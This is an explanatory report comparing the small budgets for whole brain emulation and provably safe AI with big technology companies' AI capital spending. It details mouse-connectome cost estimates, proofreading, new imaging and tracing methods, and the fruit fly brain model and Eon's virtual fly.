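# Funding for brain emulation and verified AI compared with frontier AI spending

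## The two routes and the kinds of money being compared

Whole brain emulation and formally verified AI are two proposed routes to advanced artificial intelligence that people could keep under control. The first would copy a brain in software closely enough that the copy behaves like the original. The second would produce AI systems, or outputs from AI systems, with a mathematical proof that they have some desired property. Both have small budgets. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, is putting £59 million over four years into provable safety, according to its *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned almost $750 billion of capital expenditure (data centres, chips and other assets that last for years) for 2026 alone, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд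 на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026).

### Copying a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a program a simulation if it matches the brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation if it matches them because the same causes operate inside it, down to some chosen level of biological detail. The distinction comes from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent an answer, because a diary holds far less information than the diarist's brain. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

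Building a brain emulation takes three capabilities. First, researchers have to record which neurons fire in a living brain, when, and in response to what. They use electrodes, or fluorescent indicators that they watch through a microscope, and they can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light to see what changes elsewhere. Second, they need a connectome, which is a complete map of a brain's neurons and the connections between them. Making one destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. Third, modellers have to build a running program. They use the connectome to set which model neurons connect to which, tune how each one responds using some of the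 recordings, and test the program against the recordings they held back.

Wiring and activity data can't replace each other. A connectome alone doesn't show how readily a neuron fires or how strongly it acts on its neighbours, and many different settings of a model can fit the same recording. Progress on the two is also uneven. Researchers have complete connectomes for the worm *C. elegans* and for adult fruit flies, but the largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is about a cubic millimetre. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and roughly half of the 300 or so neurons in *C. elegans*. Zanichelli and colleagues expect mapping to keep scaling up, since dead tissue can be imaged for as long as necessary. Recording from every neuron of a living mammal runs into physical limits, so emulating a mammal will require inferring much of the activity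 from the structure, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

There is no settled standard for how much biology a model must include to count as a brain emulation, and the choice of standard affects the cost. The full report counts a model as "whole brain" if it includes 90% of the neurons, while the summary on the project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, requires 95% of neurons across 95% of the volume. The summary also defines a "minimal" emulation as one with nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a variety of cell types, and simple model neurons that run at the speed of real spikes. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, requires much more for a biologically faithful emulation, including interacting chemical signals, connections that grow and die back, and a virtual body.

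Learning is the expensive part of that difference. Neurons and their connections change with experience over minutes to weeks, and the rules for these changes (the update rules) are poorly understood. Most demonstrations so far leave them out. A model with frozen connections could not form a new memory, though the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that it might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes.

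### Why an emulation might be easier to trust

Today's commercial AI is *de novo* AI, which means that engineers build or train it from scratch, without copying a brain. Advocates of emulation hope to skip the hardest part of making such a system safe. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) states this hope most briefly, saying that software intelligence would share human values simply because it was copied from a human brain.

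Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, makes this argument in more detail. Developers of de novo AI must define ideas like fairness or happiness in a form the machine can use, which looks extremely hard. An emulation would already understand these ideas as well as the person whose brain was copied. Brains also survive small disturbances, so small copying errors might do little harm, and psychologists and psychiatrists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies as they now screen people. The first emulation would be one more human-level mind in a world of 7 billion, none of whom had been able to take over, and its messy architecture would make rapid self-improvement difficult. Eth expects de novo AI to follow eventually and to be more powerful, but sees a benefit in having it built by intelligent, carefully chosen emulations that think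 faster than biological humans.

Much of this depends on the copy being good, and the claim about small errors is the weakest part. The 2026 memo accepts that moment-to-moment signalling seems robust, since patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. But it argues that learning and mood are more easily disturbed. Antidepressants, sedatives, lost sleep and even a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably change how people feel, remember or reason. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules could therefore be perfectly coherent and still not be the person anyone chose to copy. The memo says the result might be someone "effectively drunk or insane", and adds that researchers can already see far more of what goes on inside a language model than inside a person.

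Even people sympathetic to emulation have not assumed that emulations would be trustworthy. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, writes that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, loyal and humane, but nothing in the definition of an emulation guarantees these traits. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the path to emulation is also risky, because partial emulations must come before whole ones, and AI developers could use what they learn from the partial ones to build more capable systems without any person's values. Eth shares this worry and follows Bostrom in rating AI that only borrows from the brain's design as less safe than either an emulation or AI built from scratch.

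### What a proof guarantees

Emulation would let people avoid writing down what they value, but formal verification requires them to write down exactly what they want. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, which is a precise written statement of what the system must or must not do. A computer checks each step of the proof.

Take a program that receives two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, and has to return the larger. One line is enough: if *a* is at least *b*, return *a*; otherwise return *b*. Writing *r* for the result, a specification could require the following for every possible *a* and *b*:

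- *r* ≥ *a*
- *r* ≥ *b*
- *r* = *a* or *r* = *b*

The proof has two cases. If *a* ≥ *b*, the program returns *a*, so *r* = *a*. That satisfies the first and last conditions, and the middle one follows from the assumption that *a* ≥ *b*. If *a* < *b*, the program returns *b*, and the same reasoning works with the letters swapped. Every pair of numbers falls under one of these cases, so the proof covers all of them, which testing can't do because there are infinitely many pairs.

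Without the last condition, a program that returns |*a*| + |*b*| satisfies the remaining conditions, since that sum is never smaller than either number. Given 3 and 4, it returns 7. The proof that the program meets the specification is valid, and a computer would accept it, but the program is useless. The fault is in the specification, and a proof checker can't detect it because it compares the program only with the specification, not with what the programmer wanted.

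The complete specification also has gaps. It sets no limit on how long the program may take. The proof assumes that the compiler and chip work correctly and that the numbers were entered correctly. If *a* and *b* are two doctors' upper limits for a drug dose, the verified program will always return the larger number, even though the smaller one is the cautious answer.

Verification is harder for AI for two reasons. The program is a trained network with billions of adjustable numbers, and the property people want, such as a power grid staying up, concerns the physical world rather than numbers alone. ARIA's programme therefore pairs proofs with scientific models of the world, and a proof about a model of the grid applies to the real grid only as far as the model is accurate. When engineers can't get certainty, they may settle for a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper bound on the probability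 of a blackout. "Verified AI" includes these guarantees. It also includes systems where nobody has proved anything about the AI itself, but each answer comes with a proof that a computer can check.

### Kinds of money

The funding figures in press releases and news stories measure several different things. A commitment is money promised to a programme over its whole life, which the programme may spend slowly or never receive in full. ARIA's £59 million is a commitment, of which the first call for proposals offered £3.5 million. Schons recounts that the European Union launched its Human Brain Project in 2013 with a commitment of roughly €1 billion over a decade. Money raised from investors is similar, because a start-up receives the headline sum once and has to make it last.

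Yearly spending is the amount an organisation or field spends in twelve months. The 2026 memo's guess for brain emulation worldwide is in the low tens of millions of dollars. By that guess, the Human Brain Project, at about €100 million a year, was several times larger than the whole field is now. The memo also puts basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year, while Schons's estimate works out at $0.8 billion a year (about $8 billion over ten years). Figures for whole fields are uncertain, and a gap of that size between two informed estimates is normal.

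Capital expenditure is spending on long-lasting assets, which for the big technology companies means processors and servers, plus the buildings, power supply, cooling and network links around them, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). It leaves out most salaries and the electricity bill. It also matters whether a figure is a forecast, a sum already spent or a running total. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives all three for the same four companies: $720–740 billion forecast for 2026, a little under the press figure; more than $515 billion spent by the end of September; and more than $2 trillion over the companies' lifetimes.

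A company's research budget is another kind of money, which pays largely for people and covers everything the company is developing. Schons points out that Apple spent about 25 times as much on research and development as the world spent on basic neuroscience over a similar period. The comparison shows how little is spent on basic neuroscience, but not how much anyone spent on AI, because Apple's budget also covers products such as phones.

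The last kind of figure is an estimate of what a project would cost. Nobody has promised or spent this money, and the estimate can vary widely with the method. The memo's author estimates that scanning one human brain would cost around $100 billion with today's electron microscopes, and perhaps $4 billion with an optimised form of expansion microscopy, a technique that swells tissue in a gel so ordinary light microscopes can resolve its connections.

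An invented example shows how mixing these changes the result. An institute wins $40 million to map a squid's brain over four years and spends $10 million a year. A technology company spends $1 billion a year on data centres and $400 million a year on research. One journalist divides the company's data-centre spending by the institute's yearly spending and reports a gap of 100 to 1. Another divides the company's yearly research budget by the institute's whole grant and reports 10 to 1. Both use correct figures, but the second compares one year of spending with four, which shrinks the ratio by a factor of 4, and uses research instead of data centres, which shrinks it by another factor of 2.5. Comparing yearly research spending on both sides gives 40 to 1.

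ARIA's £59 million commitment comes to a little under £15 million a year over four years. Dividing one year of the four companies' capital expenditure by the whole commitment therefore understates the yearly gap by a factor of four.

### What counts

Money counts towards the emulation route if it pays for emulating a whole brain or for mapping a whole brain's connectome, which any emulation needs. It counts towards the proof route if it pays for AI whose workings or outputs come with machine-checked proofs or quantitative safety guarantees. The report also includes cost estimates for such projects, but only as estimates.

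This comparison excludes funding for brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals between a living brain and a machine without producing a copy of the brain. This needs stating because the field shares funders, meetings and a good deal of rhetoric with brain emulation. For example, Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) treats both as technologies that might be sped up to make AI safer.

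The emulation figures also exclude general neuroscience. The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers 'dream big' amid shifts in leadership, funding* lists four priorities for the next decade of the United States' BRAIN Initiative, a large public programme for neuroscience tools: integrating its databases, informing precise therapies for brain circuits, understanding human neuroscience, and research that joins neuroscience with AI. Emulation isn't among them. Including all basic neuroscience would make the emulation total more than ten times as large, and most of the added money would fund people who don't intend to work on emulation.

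Emulation research shares some equipment and methods with work on the other side of this line. Researchers may use a microscope bought with a general neuroscience grant to image slices for a connectome, and emulation researchers use recording methods developed for other purposes. The emulation column therefore understates the science the field can draw on, though it is a fair measure of spending on emulation itself.

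## Mapping a mouse brain: from billions of dollars to perhaps $100 million

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons in roughly 500 cubic millimetres, about 500 times the volume of the largest pieces of mammalian brain mapped so far down to single connections. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, published a plan for mapping the whole mouse brain at a total cost of between $8 billion and $22 billion. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that these figures made brain emulation look absurd to him, but he now thinks $100 million and five years could be enough. Most of the difference in cost comes from proofreading.

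### From tissue to wiring diagram

The established method is to fix the brain chemically, slice it and image the slices with electron microscopes, because ordinary light microscopes can't separate points less than about 200 nanometres apart. Many of the structures that matter are 10 or 20 times smaller than that.

Each pixel stands for a cube of tissue about 10 nanometres on a side. A whole mouse brain contains 5 × 10¹⁷ such cubes. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that at two bytes per cube, the images would fill an exabyte, which is a million terabytes.

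Software then aligns the images and traces the neurons. It sometimes breaks one neuron into several pieces (a split error) or joins two neurons into one (a merge error). Lost or damaged sections cause more breaks. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody has yet traced neurons through even one millimetre of sliced tissue in all three dimensions.

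Proofreaders then scroll through the images and repair the errors by hand. A fruit fly neuron takes them 20 to 30 minutes, according to Schons, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more because it is much larger and has more branches. The best evidence on mouse tissue comes from MICrONS, a consortium that mapped about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Its proofreaders had made 1,046,656 corrections by September 2024, according to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. The volume holds an estimated 120,000 neurons, but Payne and colleagues count only about 1,500 that the consortium had traced comprehensively.

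### Why proofreading cost billions

According to Schons, Wellcome's plan called for running 20 electron microscopes continuously for about five years, at a cost of $200–300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapts the same estimate and includes $400 million a year for two years of aligning images and tracing neurons by computer. Asimov Press's *Barcoding Brains* rounds the whole estimate to 15 years and $10 billion, which is near the low end of the cost range.

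Manual proofreading would take far more working time than imaging. Twenty microscopes running for five years make 100 microscope-years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics*, a summary of the plan, estimates that manual proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years, or 1,000 for each microscope-year. Finishing the proofreading in 15 years would take about 6,700 people working full time. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

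Even 100,000 person-years may be too low. At 2,000 working hours a year, it allows just under three hours per neuron, far less than the 40 hours that proofreading a mouse neuron can take today. At 40 hours for every neuron, the total would be 1.4 million person-years. Proofreading the fly brain took an estimated 33 person-years, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, and Payne gives the mouse brain as about 6,500 times larger, so scaling by size alone gives about 215,000 person-years. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) cites the same Wellcome plan for a range of 300,000 to 1 million person-years.

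That higher range also fits the dollar figures better. Dividing $7 billion by 300,000, or $21 billion by 1 million, gives $21,000–23,000 per person-year, which could be what proofreaders cost where wages are low. With 100,000 person-years, the same budgets would come to $70,000–210,000 per person-year. The labour estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten, and the cost estimate by at least the factor of three in Wellcome's range.

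The imaging estimate may also be too low, but correcting it would change the total much less. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* cites a speed at which four microscopes could image a cubic millimetre in five weeks. At that speed, imaging a mouse brain in five years would take 38 microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest 40 to 50. Doubling Wellcome's 20 machines might add $200–300 million, compared with at least $7 billion for proofreading.

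### Swelling the tissue

Expansion microscopy, first reported in 2015, makes the electron microscope unnecessary. It uses a gel, similar to the absorbent material in nappies, that pulls the structures inside the tissue apart as it swells. After a tenfold expansion, a microscope that can separate points 200 nanometres apart can separate points originally 20 nanometres apart in the brain. But expansion also leaves far more material to image. Swelling a mouse brain 16-fold in every direction would increase its volume about 4,000 times, from half a cubic centimetre to two litres.

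Zanichelli and colleagues describe a test of one version, LICONN, on about a million cubic microns of mouse cortex. The team expanded the tissue about 16-fold and imaged it in 6.5 hours, at a resolution of about 20 nanometres across and 50 nanometres in depth, which was sharp enough to trace the densely packed neurons. The sample was one 500,000th of a mouse brain. At the same speed, one microscope would need about 370 years to image the rest, and 75 microscopes would need about five.

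Another system, ExA-SPIM, is much faster but has much lower resolution. It images an entire mouse brain, expanded threefold, in 24 hours per colour, and the equipment costs only about $175,000–250,000. With fourfold expansion it resolves about 250 nanometres, which is far too coarse for tracing every neuron, so its developers traced a sparse set of labelled cells. A new lens and more expansion should improve the resolution to 50–150 nanometres.

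Payne expects light microscopes and expanded tissue to match the resolution and speed of electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost. LICONN has achieved the resolution and ExA-SPIM the speed, but neither has achieved both. Whatever its cost, expansion also lets technicians stain tissue to show which proteins are present at each connection. Modellers need that information to estimate how the connection behaves, and the grey images from electron microscopes don't provide it.

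### Giving each neuron a barcode

Staining can also label individual neurons so that software is less likely to confuse them. Payne works at E11 Bio, a focused research organisation, which is a non-profit run like a start-up to work on one technical problem. Its method, PRISM, starts by injecting a mouse's brain with viruses that each carry the gene for one of 18 protein tags. Each neuron picks up a random selection of tags, usually three to six, which spread throughout the cell. After the mouse dies, technicians expand the tissue and make the tags visible over seven rounds of staining, imaging and washing.

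Each tag is either present or absent, so 18 tags allow 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 combinations. Two nearby fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same neuron, even when the tissue between them is missing, so the software can rejoin them without human help.

Payne and colleagues tested PRISM on 10 million cubic microns of mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory, after expanding the tissue fivefold. About 80% of the cells had a barcode that no other cell in the sample shared. The main measure was how far the software could follow a neuron before making an error. Using the barcodes during tracing quadrupled that distance, and using them again to rejoin broken pieces roughly doubled it, for an eightfold gain overall.

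That improvement is real but smaller than the headline number might suggest, because the comparison was with a single-colour version of the same images, not with the best tracing of electron microscope images. It also covered only neurons that had picked up tags, while a connectome needs every neuron. Payne and colleagues say the next step is to combine PRISM with stains that show the rest of the tissue. They also suggest doubling the number of tags from 18 to 36, which would raise the number of possible barcodes to about 69 billion. With 18 tags, many of a mouse's 70 million neurons would have to share a barcode.

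The sample was 1/50,000 of a mouse brain. In 2024 Payne planned to increase the volume about tenfold every year and to be ready for a complete mouse connectome within five years. At that rate, reaching a whole brain would take about 4.7 years, so the schedule has no room for a year's delay.

### Better tracing software

Google's PATHFINDER improves the software that traces neurons, without altering the tissue. The program identifies short segments of neurons, then tries different ways of joining them. A neural network trained on thousands of human-checked reconstructions scores how closely each proposed shape resembles a real neuron. Implausible shapes are probably mistakes, so the program rejects them before proofreading.

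The developers tested PATHFINDER on all the axons (the long fibres that carry a neuron's outgoing signals) in a volume of mouse cortex they had imaged with electron microscopes. PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors as earlier software. Schons puts the reduction in human proofreading at about 80-fold and the speed at 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour.

If that is the speed of one proofreader working with PATHFINDER, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years. In a later Google result, *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) added artificial neuron shapes to PATHFINDER's training data and reduced its errors by 4.4%. They equate this with saving 157 person-years on a complete mouse brain. If 157 is 4.4% of the work, the whole job would take about 3,600 person-years, which is close to the first estimate.

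An 80-fold gain that leaves 3,600 person-years of proofreading implies a starting point of nearly 300,000, which matches only the higher estimates. Measured against Wellcome's 100,000 person-years, the gain is about 28-fold. The remaining work would cost about $80 million at $22,000 per person-year and $360 million at $100,000.

These sums assume that PATHFINDER will do as well in the rest of the brain as it did in one volume of cortex. Januszewski and Rieger, of Google, call the reconstruction of whole mammalian brains "far out of reach" and say that human checking remains the most time-consuming step. Even a fly brain still requires years of checking, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*. Other groups are trying to automate more of this work. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) released 716,485 expert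 proofreading decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue, and trained a model to correct both split and merge errors. They too say that proofreading limits the speed of the whole process.

### What the $100 million estimate assumes

Schons gives two prices for a mouse connectome. He first writes that the three advances could make one possible in about five years for $100 million. Later in the essay, he puts the first connectome in the "low hundreds of millions" and further ones in the tens of millions because the microscopes would already be paid for. The later estimate depends on software doing nearly all the proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues list a first mouse connectome among projects costing "$100M+", which is compatible with either price.

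The figures above are enough to rebuild the estimate. The middle column below keeps the electron microscopes and adds PATHFINDER. The last column switches to expanded tissue. It uses Payne's projection that imaging would cost a tenth as much and computing a tenth to a hundredth as much, and it assumes proofreading would be as fast as with PATHFINDER.

| Step | Wellcome's 2023 estimate | Electron microscopes with PATHFINDER | Expanded tissue, if all the savings hold |
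|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $200–300 million | $20–30 million |
| Alignment and automatic tracing | $800 million | $800 million | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $80–360 million | $80–360 million |
| Total | $8–22 billion | $1.1–1.5 billion | $110–470 million |

PATHFINDER alone would bring the price down to a little over $1 billion. Getting from there to $100 million requires cheap imaging and computing, for which the evidence is weaker because it comes from projections in a company officer's roadmap rather than a measured large-scale run. The figures in the last column also depend on two separate lines of work combining well. PATHFINDER's results come from grey electron microscope images, and PRISM's from coloured images of expanded tissue. Payne and colleagues propose combining the approaches but haven't yet reported doing it. "Low hundreds of millions"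 is therefore the better of Schons's two figures for planning, and $100 million is what the project might cost if everything goes well.

Storage could make either figure too low. Payne warns that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so the project would have to compress the data as it arrived. This seems feasible, as Zanichelli and colleagues cite software that shrinks electron microscope images by up to 128 times without harming the later tracing.

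The cheaper estimates require a large drop in the cost per neuron. The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on small animals has brought that down to about $100. Rodent neurons are harder, and Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. At that price, proofreading a mouse brain would cost $70 billion, more than three times the top of Wellcome's range. A $100 million connectome would cost $1.43 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues plot a trend that reaches about $1 per neuron by 2030, but it is extrapolated from past projects, most of them on small animals, so it is weak evidence about a mammal.

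Some researchers outside Google are more hopeful than Januszewski and Rieger. In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024), Collins, Huffman and Koene judged that the technology wasn't yet fully mature but was advancing fast enough to make mapping a mouse brain feasible in the near future. Huffman has also worked on E11 Bio's team, so their assessment isn't an independent check on Payne's forecast.

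### Who is paying

The largest programme is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched in 2023. Zanichelli and colleagues put its funding at $150 million for 11 projects over five years, or about $30 million a year. According to Schons, the programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033.

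The programme's $150 million buys only a thirtieth of a brain, while $100 million might buy a whole one, partly because the programme pays for developing tools as well as using them. It also began before PATHFINDER and PRISM existed in their published forms, and its main mapping projects rely on electron microscopes. One of them, led by Harvard, has a budget of $33 million to reconstruct and proofread 10 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus. Simply multiplying by 50 gives $1.65 billion for a whole brain, close to the middle column of the table. *Google Research embarks on effort to map a mouse brain* (Januszewski, 2023) announced this project, in which Google is a partner. Another project, led by the Allen Institute in Seattle, received about $6.1 million in its first year to image up to 10 cubic millimetres from a circuit that links the cortex with deeper parts of the brain.

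In 2024, after publishing its plan, Wellcome funded equipment at the Medical Research Council's Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, whose researchers had asked for £15.2 million. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* lists the main purchase as Britain's first multi-beam scanning electron microscope, which collects data far faster than a single-beam machine. One of the laboratory's four aims concerns parts of the mouse brain below the cortex. The others concern learning in flies, more complex insect brains and the common layout of vertebrate brains, so only some of the money counts towards a mouse connectome.

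Convergent Research, which creates focused research organisations, launched E11 Bio. Payne describes E11 Bio as philanthropically funded but doesn't name the donors or give a budget. E11 Bio made the most ambitious cost forecast, but without a budget its spending is the hardest to compare with that of other groups.

Public money in the United States has become less dependable. Funding for the BRAIN Initiative, the parent programme of BRAIN CONNECTS, had grown to $680 million by 2023 but fell to $321 million in fiscal 2025, according to The Transmitter. The government also dismissed one of the initiative's two co-directors, and the other post had had no permanent holder since June 2024. Changes in NIH priorities in early 2025 also seem to have affected the Harvard project, although Zanichelli and colleagues report that its technical work appears to be continuing without NIH support.

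Eve Marder, a neuroscientist at Brandeis University, told The Transmitter that colleagues were struggling to keep their laboratories open amid cancelled grants and hiring freezes. Joshua Sanes of Harvard guessed that the United States wouldn't achieve the initiative's goals within ten years if politics continued on the same course. Congressional committees have proposed adding $108 million for 2026. Even if Congress approved all of it, the initiative would have $429 million, more than a third below its 2023 level.

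## Emulating a fruit fly: what a small budget has produced

An adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, one 500th as many as a mouse. No animal with a larger brain has a complete connectome yet. Recent work on small animals has cost about $100 per neuron, which would put a connectome of the fly's size at about $14 million. Schons expects further connectomes of this size to cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars if software takes over nearly all the proofreading.

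The FlyWire consortium published the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain in October 2024. The same month, *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne et al., 2024) described a running model of the whole brain, built from an earlier version of the map with 127,400 proofread neurons. The published map has 139,255, according to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, so the model covers 91% of them. That meets the 90% standard for a "whole brain" but not the stricter 95% one.

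### From a wiring diagram to a running model

Each model neuron has a voltage that rests at −52 millivolts. If the voltage reaches −45, the neuron fires, drops back to −52 and can't respond for 2.2 milliseconds. Otherwise the voltage leaks back towards rest, so modellers call this a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Two equations describe it between spikes:

- d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* + 52)) / 20
- d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / 5

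Here *v* is the voltage, *g* is the input the neuron has recently received (also in millivolts), and *t* is time in milliseconds. If an upstream neuron that excites its neighbours fires, *g* jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse, or point of contact, between the two cells. If the upstream neuron inhibits its neighbours, *g* drops by the same amount. Synapse counts come from the connectome. Software predicts from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and the modellers infer from this whether it excites or inhibits. The modelled neurons are otherwise identical.

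Suppose one neuron makes 100 synapses onto another and fires once. The input to the receiving neuron jumps by 27.5 millivolts, but it fades faster than the voltage can follow, so the voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts. The receiving neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire. If two such neurons fire together, the rise is about 8.7 millivolts, which is enough. If an inhibitory neuron with 100 synapses fires at the same moment, it cancels the input from one of the two, and the receiving neuron does not fire.

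The team tuned only one number, the 0.275. They set it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the base of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The other constants come from earlier studies of flies.

### How well it matched real flies

In each experiment the team switched on a few sensory neurons in the model and noted which other neurons fired over one simulated second. They compared the results with experiments on living flies.

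Switching on the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run. After the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. The model correctly predicted that all ten would respond and that eight of them would activate MN9.

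Some of the model's predictions were new. Researchers had linked a group of taste neurons called Ir94e to attraction, but the model predicted that these neurons suppress feeding unless the sugar signal is strong, and both results held up in living flies. In a separate circuit for cleaning the antennae, the model predicted that one group of touch-sensitive neurons would activate a particular relay neuron and another group would not, although both connect to it directly (through 103 and 78 synapses, respectively). Recordings from real flies matched this prediction.

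The model was right on 91% of 164 predictions, but that figure makes it look better than it is. The team tested 106 of the predictions in a single screen, switching on one cell type after another to see whether the fly extended its proboscis. The model predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them caused it. It predicted no movement for the other 95, but 4 of those caused it too. The model was therefore right on 101 of 106, or 95%. But only 14 types caused any movement, so predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87%. Shiu and colleagues report 84% accuracy on the predictions outside the screen.

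Most of these tests have yes-or-no answers. Schons writes that the model's firing rates and rhythms were in line with those of real flies, but Shiu and colleagues warn that the absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate and prefer to compare broad differences between conditions.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, direct electrical connections between them, and internal states such as hunger. In the model, every neuron is also silent until something stimulates it.

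That last assumption probably explains one of the model's mistakes. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third that drives feeding, so Phantom may work by stopping the second neuron from suppressing the third. In the model, the second neuron is already silent, so activating Phantom does nothing. Another cell type, Usnea, is important for feeding in real flies but not in the model. The team found signs that it relies on neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model doesn't include.

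The results also depend heavily on the predicted chemistry. A fly neuron that releases glutamate can excite or inhibit its neighbours, and the team assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed the opposite, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the screen's false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 16%.

### Why it can't learn

The connection strengths never change while the model runs. A tenth of a second after a neuron's input stops, less than 1% of the resulting voltage change remains. Loops of neurons that keep one another firing could hold a trace of the input for longer, but once they stop firing, the model returns to its starting state.

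A real fly that smells banana and then gets an electric shock can learn to avoid the smell, because the experience changes some of the connections between its neurons. The model's connections don't change, so one with 100 synapses adds 27.5 millivolts both before and after the shock. If the model approached the smell the first time, it would still approach it after a thousand shocks.

An update rule would specify how the 27.5 changes. A simple one might strengthen a connection by 1% whenever the two neurons fire within 20 milliseconds of each other. This would be easy to add to the program, but nobody would have grounds to believe that the fly uses the same rule. The fly's rule might change the connection by a different amount, depend on which neuron fired first, or require a third signal such as dopamine, and it could vary between types of neuron. A connectome can't settle these questions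 because it shows the connections of one dead animal at one moment. Researchers need to observe the same connections before and after an animal learns.

Mistakes in an update rule also compound as the model runs, whereas a mistake in a fixed connection stays the same size. Under the 1% rule, a connection doubles in strength after 70 pairings and grows about a thousandfold after 700, so the rule needs some kind of limit. If that limit were slightly wrong, the model would learn different behavior from the fly.

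### Eon's virtual fly

Shiu now works at Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up that hopes to upload human brains. In March 2026 the company released a video of a virtual fly with his model as its brain. Its chief executive called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), describes the work much more carefully.

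The body is NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints that other researchers built from an X-ray scan. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Sugar on a virtual leg activates taste neurons in the brain model, and virtual dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. The brain model then runs for one step, and the program reads the activity of a few output neurons: two types for turning, one for walking speed, one for grooming, and MN9 for feeding. These signals move the body, which changes what the fly senses next. In the video, the fly walks towards some banana, stops to clean itself when dust builds up, walks on and eats.

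Software controllers that had already learned to walk by imitating real flies move the legs, and the brain model only controls when they go forward or turn. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, do the work of these controllers. Eon's fly has none of those neurons. A real fly also has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain. Eon used only a few of them and chose by hand how strongly each one should affect the body. Eon also added a model of the fly's visual system, but describes its activity as "somewhat decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

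Preserving Hope argues that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the whole brain: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk forward. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* goes further and says that even random signals could produce what looks like fly behaviour after passing through a body that corrects them. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, wants developers to check whether a model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, not just whether the virtual fly reaches its food.

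Both objections are right about the video. Shuffling the connections, as Shiu and colleagues did in 2024, would be an easy way to test how much the wiring contributes, but Eon doesn't report trying it on the embodied fly in its account. Even a good result would mostly confirm the earlier paper's finding that the wiring carries signals from the right sensory neurons to the right outputs. Eon says the demonstration doesn't prove that structure alone can recover a fly's full range of behaviour.

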